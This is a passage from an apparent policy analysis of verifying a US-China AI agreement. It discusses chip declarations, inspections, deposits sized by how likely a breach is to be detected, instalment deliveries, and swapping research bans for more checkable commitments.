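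These checks cover only the chips that each country declares. China would probably face harder questions about its declaration, because estimates of how many chips it obtained despite export controls differ by more than a million. Washington would have to admit more inspectors to known sites, while Beijing would have to explain where its chips came from and possibly expose the companies that smuggled them.

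American negotiators could reasonably count the extra inspections as a concession, but Beijing could reply that they result from the American lead. The two governments might more easily agree on the same rules for every large data centre, whoever owned it. Selling more chips to China would make the inspections less lopsided but would also increase the number of sites to watch.

### Trading a promise that one side can't check

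If Washington delivered 100,000 chips in return for a Chinese promise to stop a certain kind of research, Beijing could count the chips, but Washington might never know whether the research had stopped. The exchange would be unfair even if both sides were honest, because only Beijing could prove a breach. Beijing could face the same problem if Washington promised to slow its own research in return for minerals.

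Offering less in return for a doubtful promise works best when the doubt comes from poor measurement, such as uncertainty about how many chips a site holds, rather than from a temptation to cheat. If Washington thought Beijing would keep its word 60% of the time, it might offer 60% as many chips. But Beijing would then have less to lose by cheating, so it could become less likely to comply.

A deposit can deter cheating. One side hands something valuable to a country or institution that both sides trust, and loses it if it breaks the agreement. The deposit must be worth more than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If a breach would be worth $300 million, the deposit must exceed $300 million, and must be larger still if the breach might go undetected.

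| Chance of catching the breach | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $333 million |
| 50% | $600 million |
| 10% | $3 billion |

A promise about chips at declared sites might need a deposit near the top of the table, and a promise about secret research could need the largest deposit. An honest country would lose more from a false accusation if the deposit were larger, so both sides would have to trust whoever judged the evidence. Even the largest deposit might not deter a country from cheating if it expected to gain a decisive lead in AI.

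Delivering the chips in instalments is more practical when inspectors can check progress before each one. With batches of 10,000, Washington would lose one batch to a breach instead of all 100,000 chips. Instalments do little for a research ban if inspectors learn nothing new between deliveries. They also fail if inspectors discover a breach only after its effect is permanent. Daley warns that governments get no advance warning if they detect a forbidden run after the developer has copied the model.

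The two governments could replace some promises that are hard to check with related ones that are easier to check. For instance, they could agree not to use the results of a type of research in training at monitored data centres, instead of promising to stop the research itself. Scher suggests reviewing the code for such training to look for new methods. The agreement wouldn't stop secret research, but it would make the results harder to use on the largest clusters.

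Identical promises to limit research would be fairer than a deal in which one government trades chips or minerals for the other's promise. Each government would still doubt the other, but neither would have given up chips or minerals for limits it couldn't verify.
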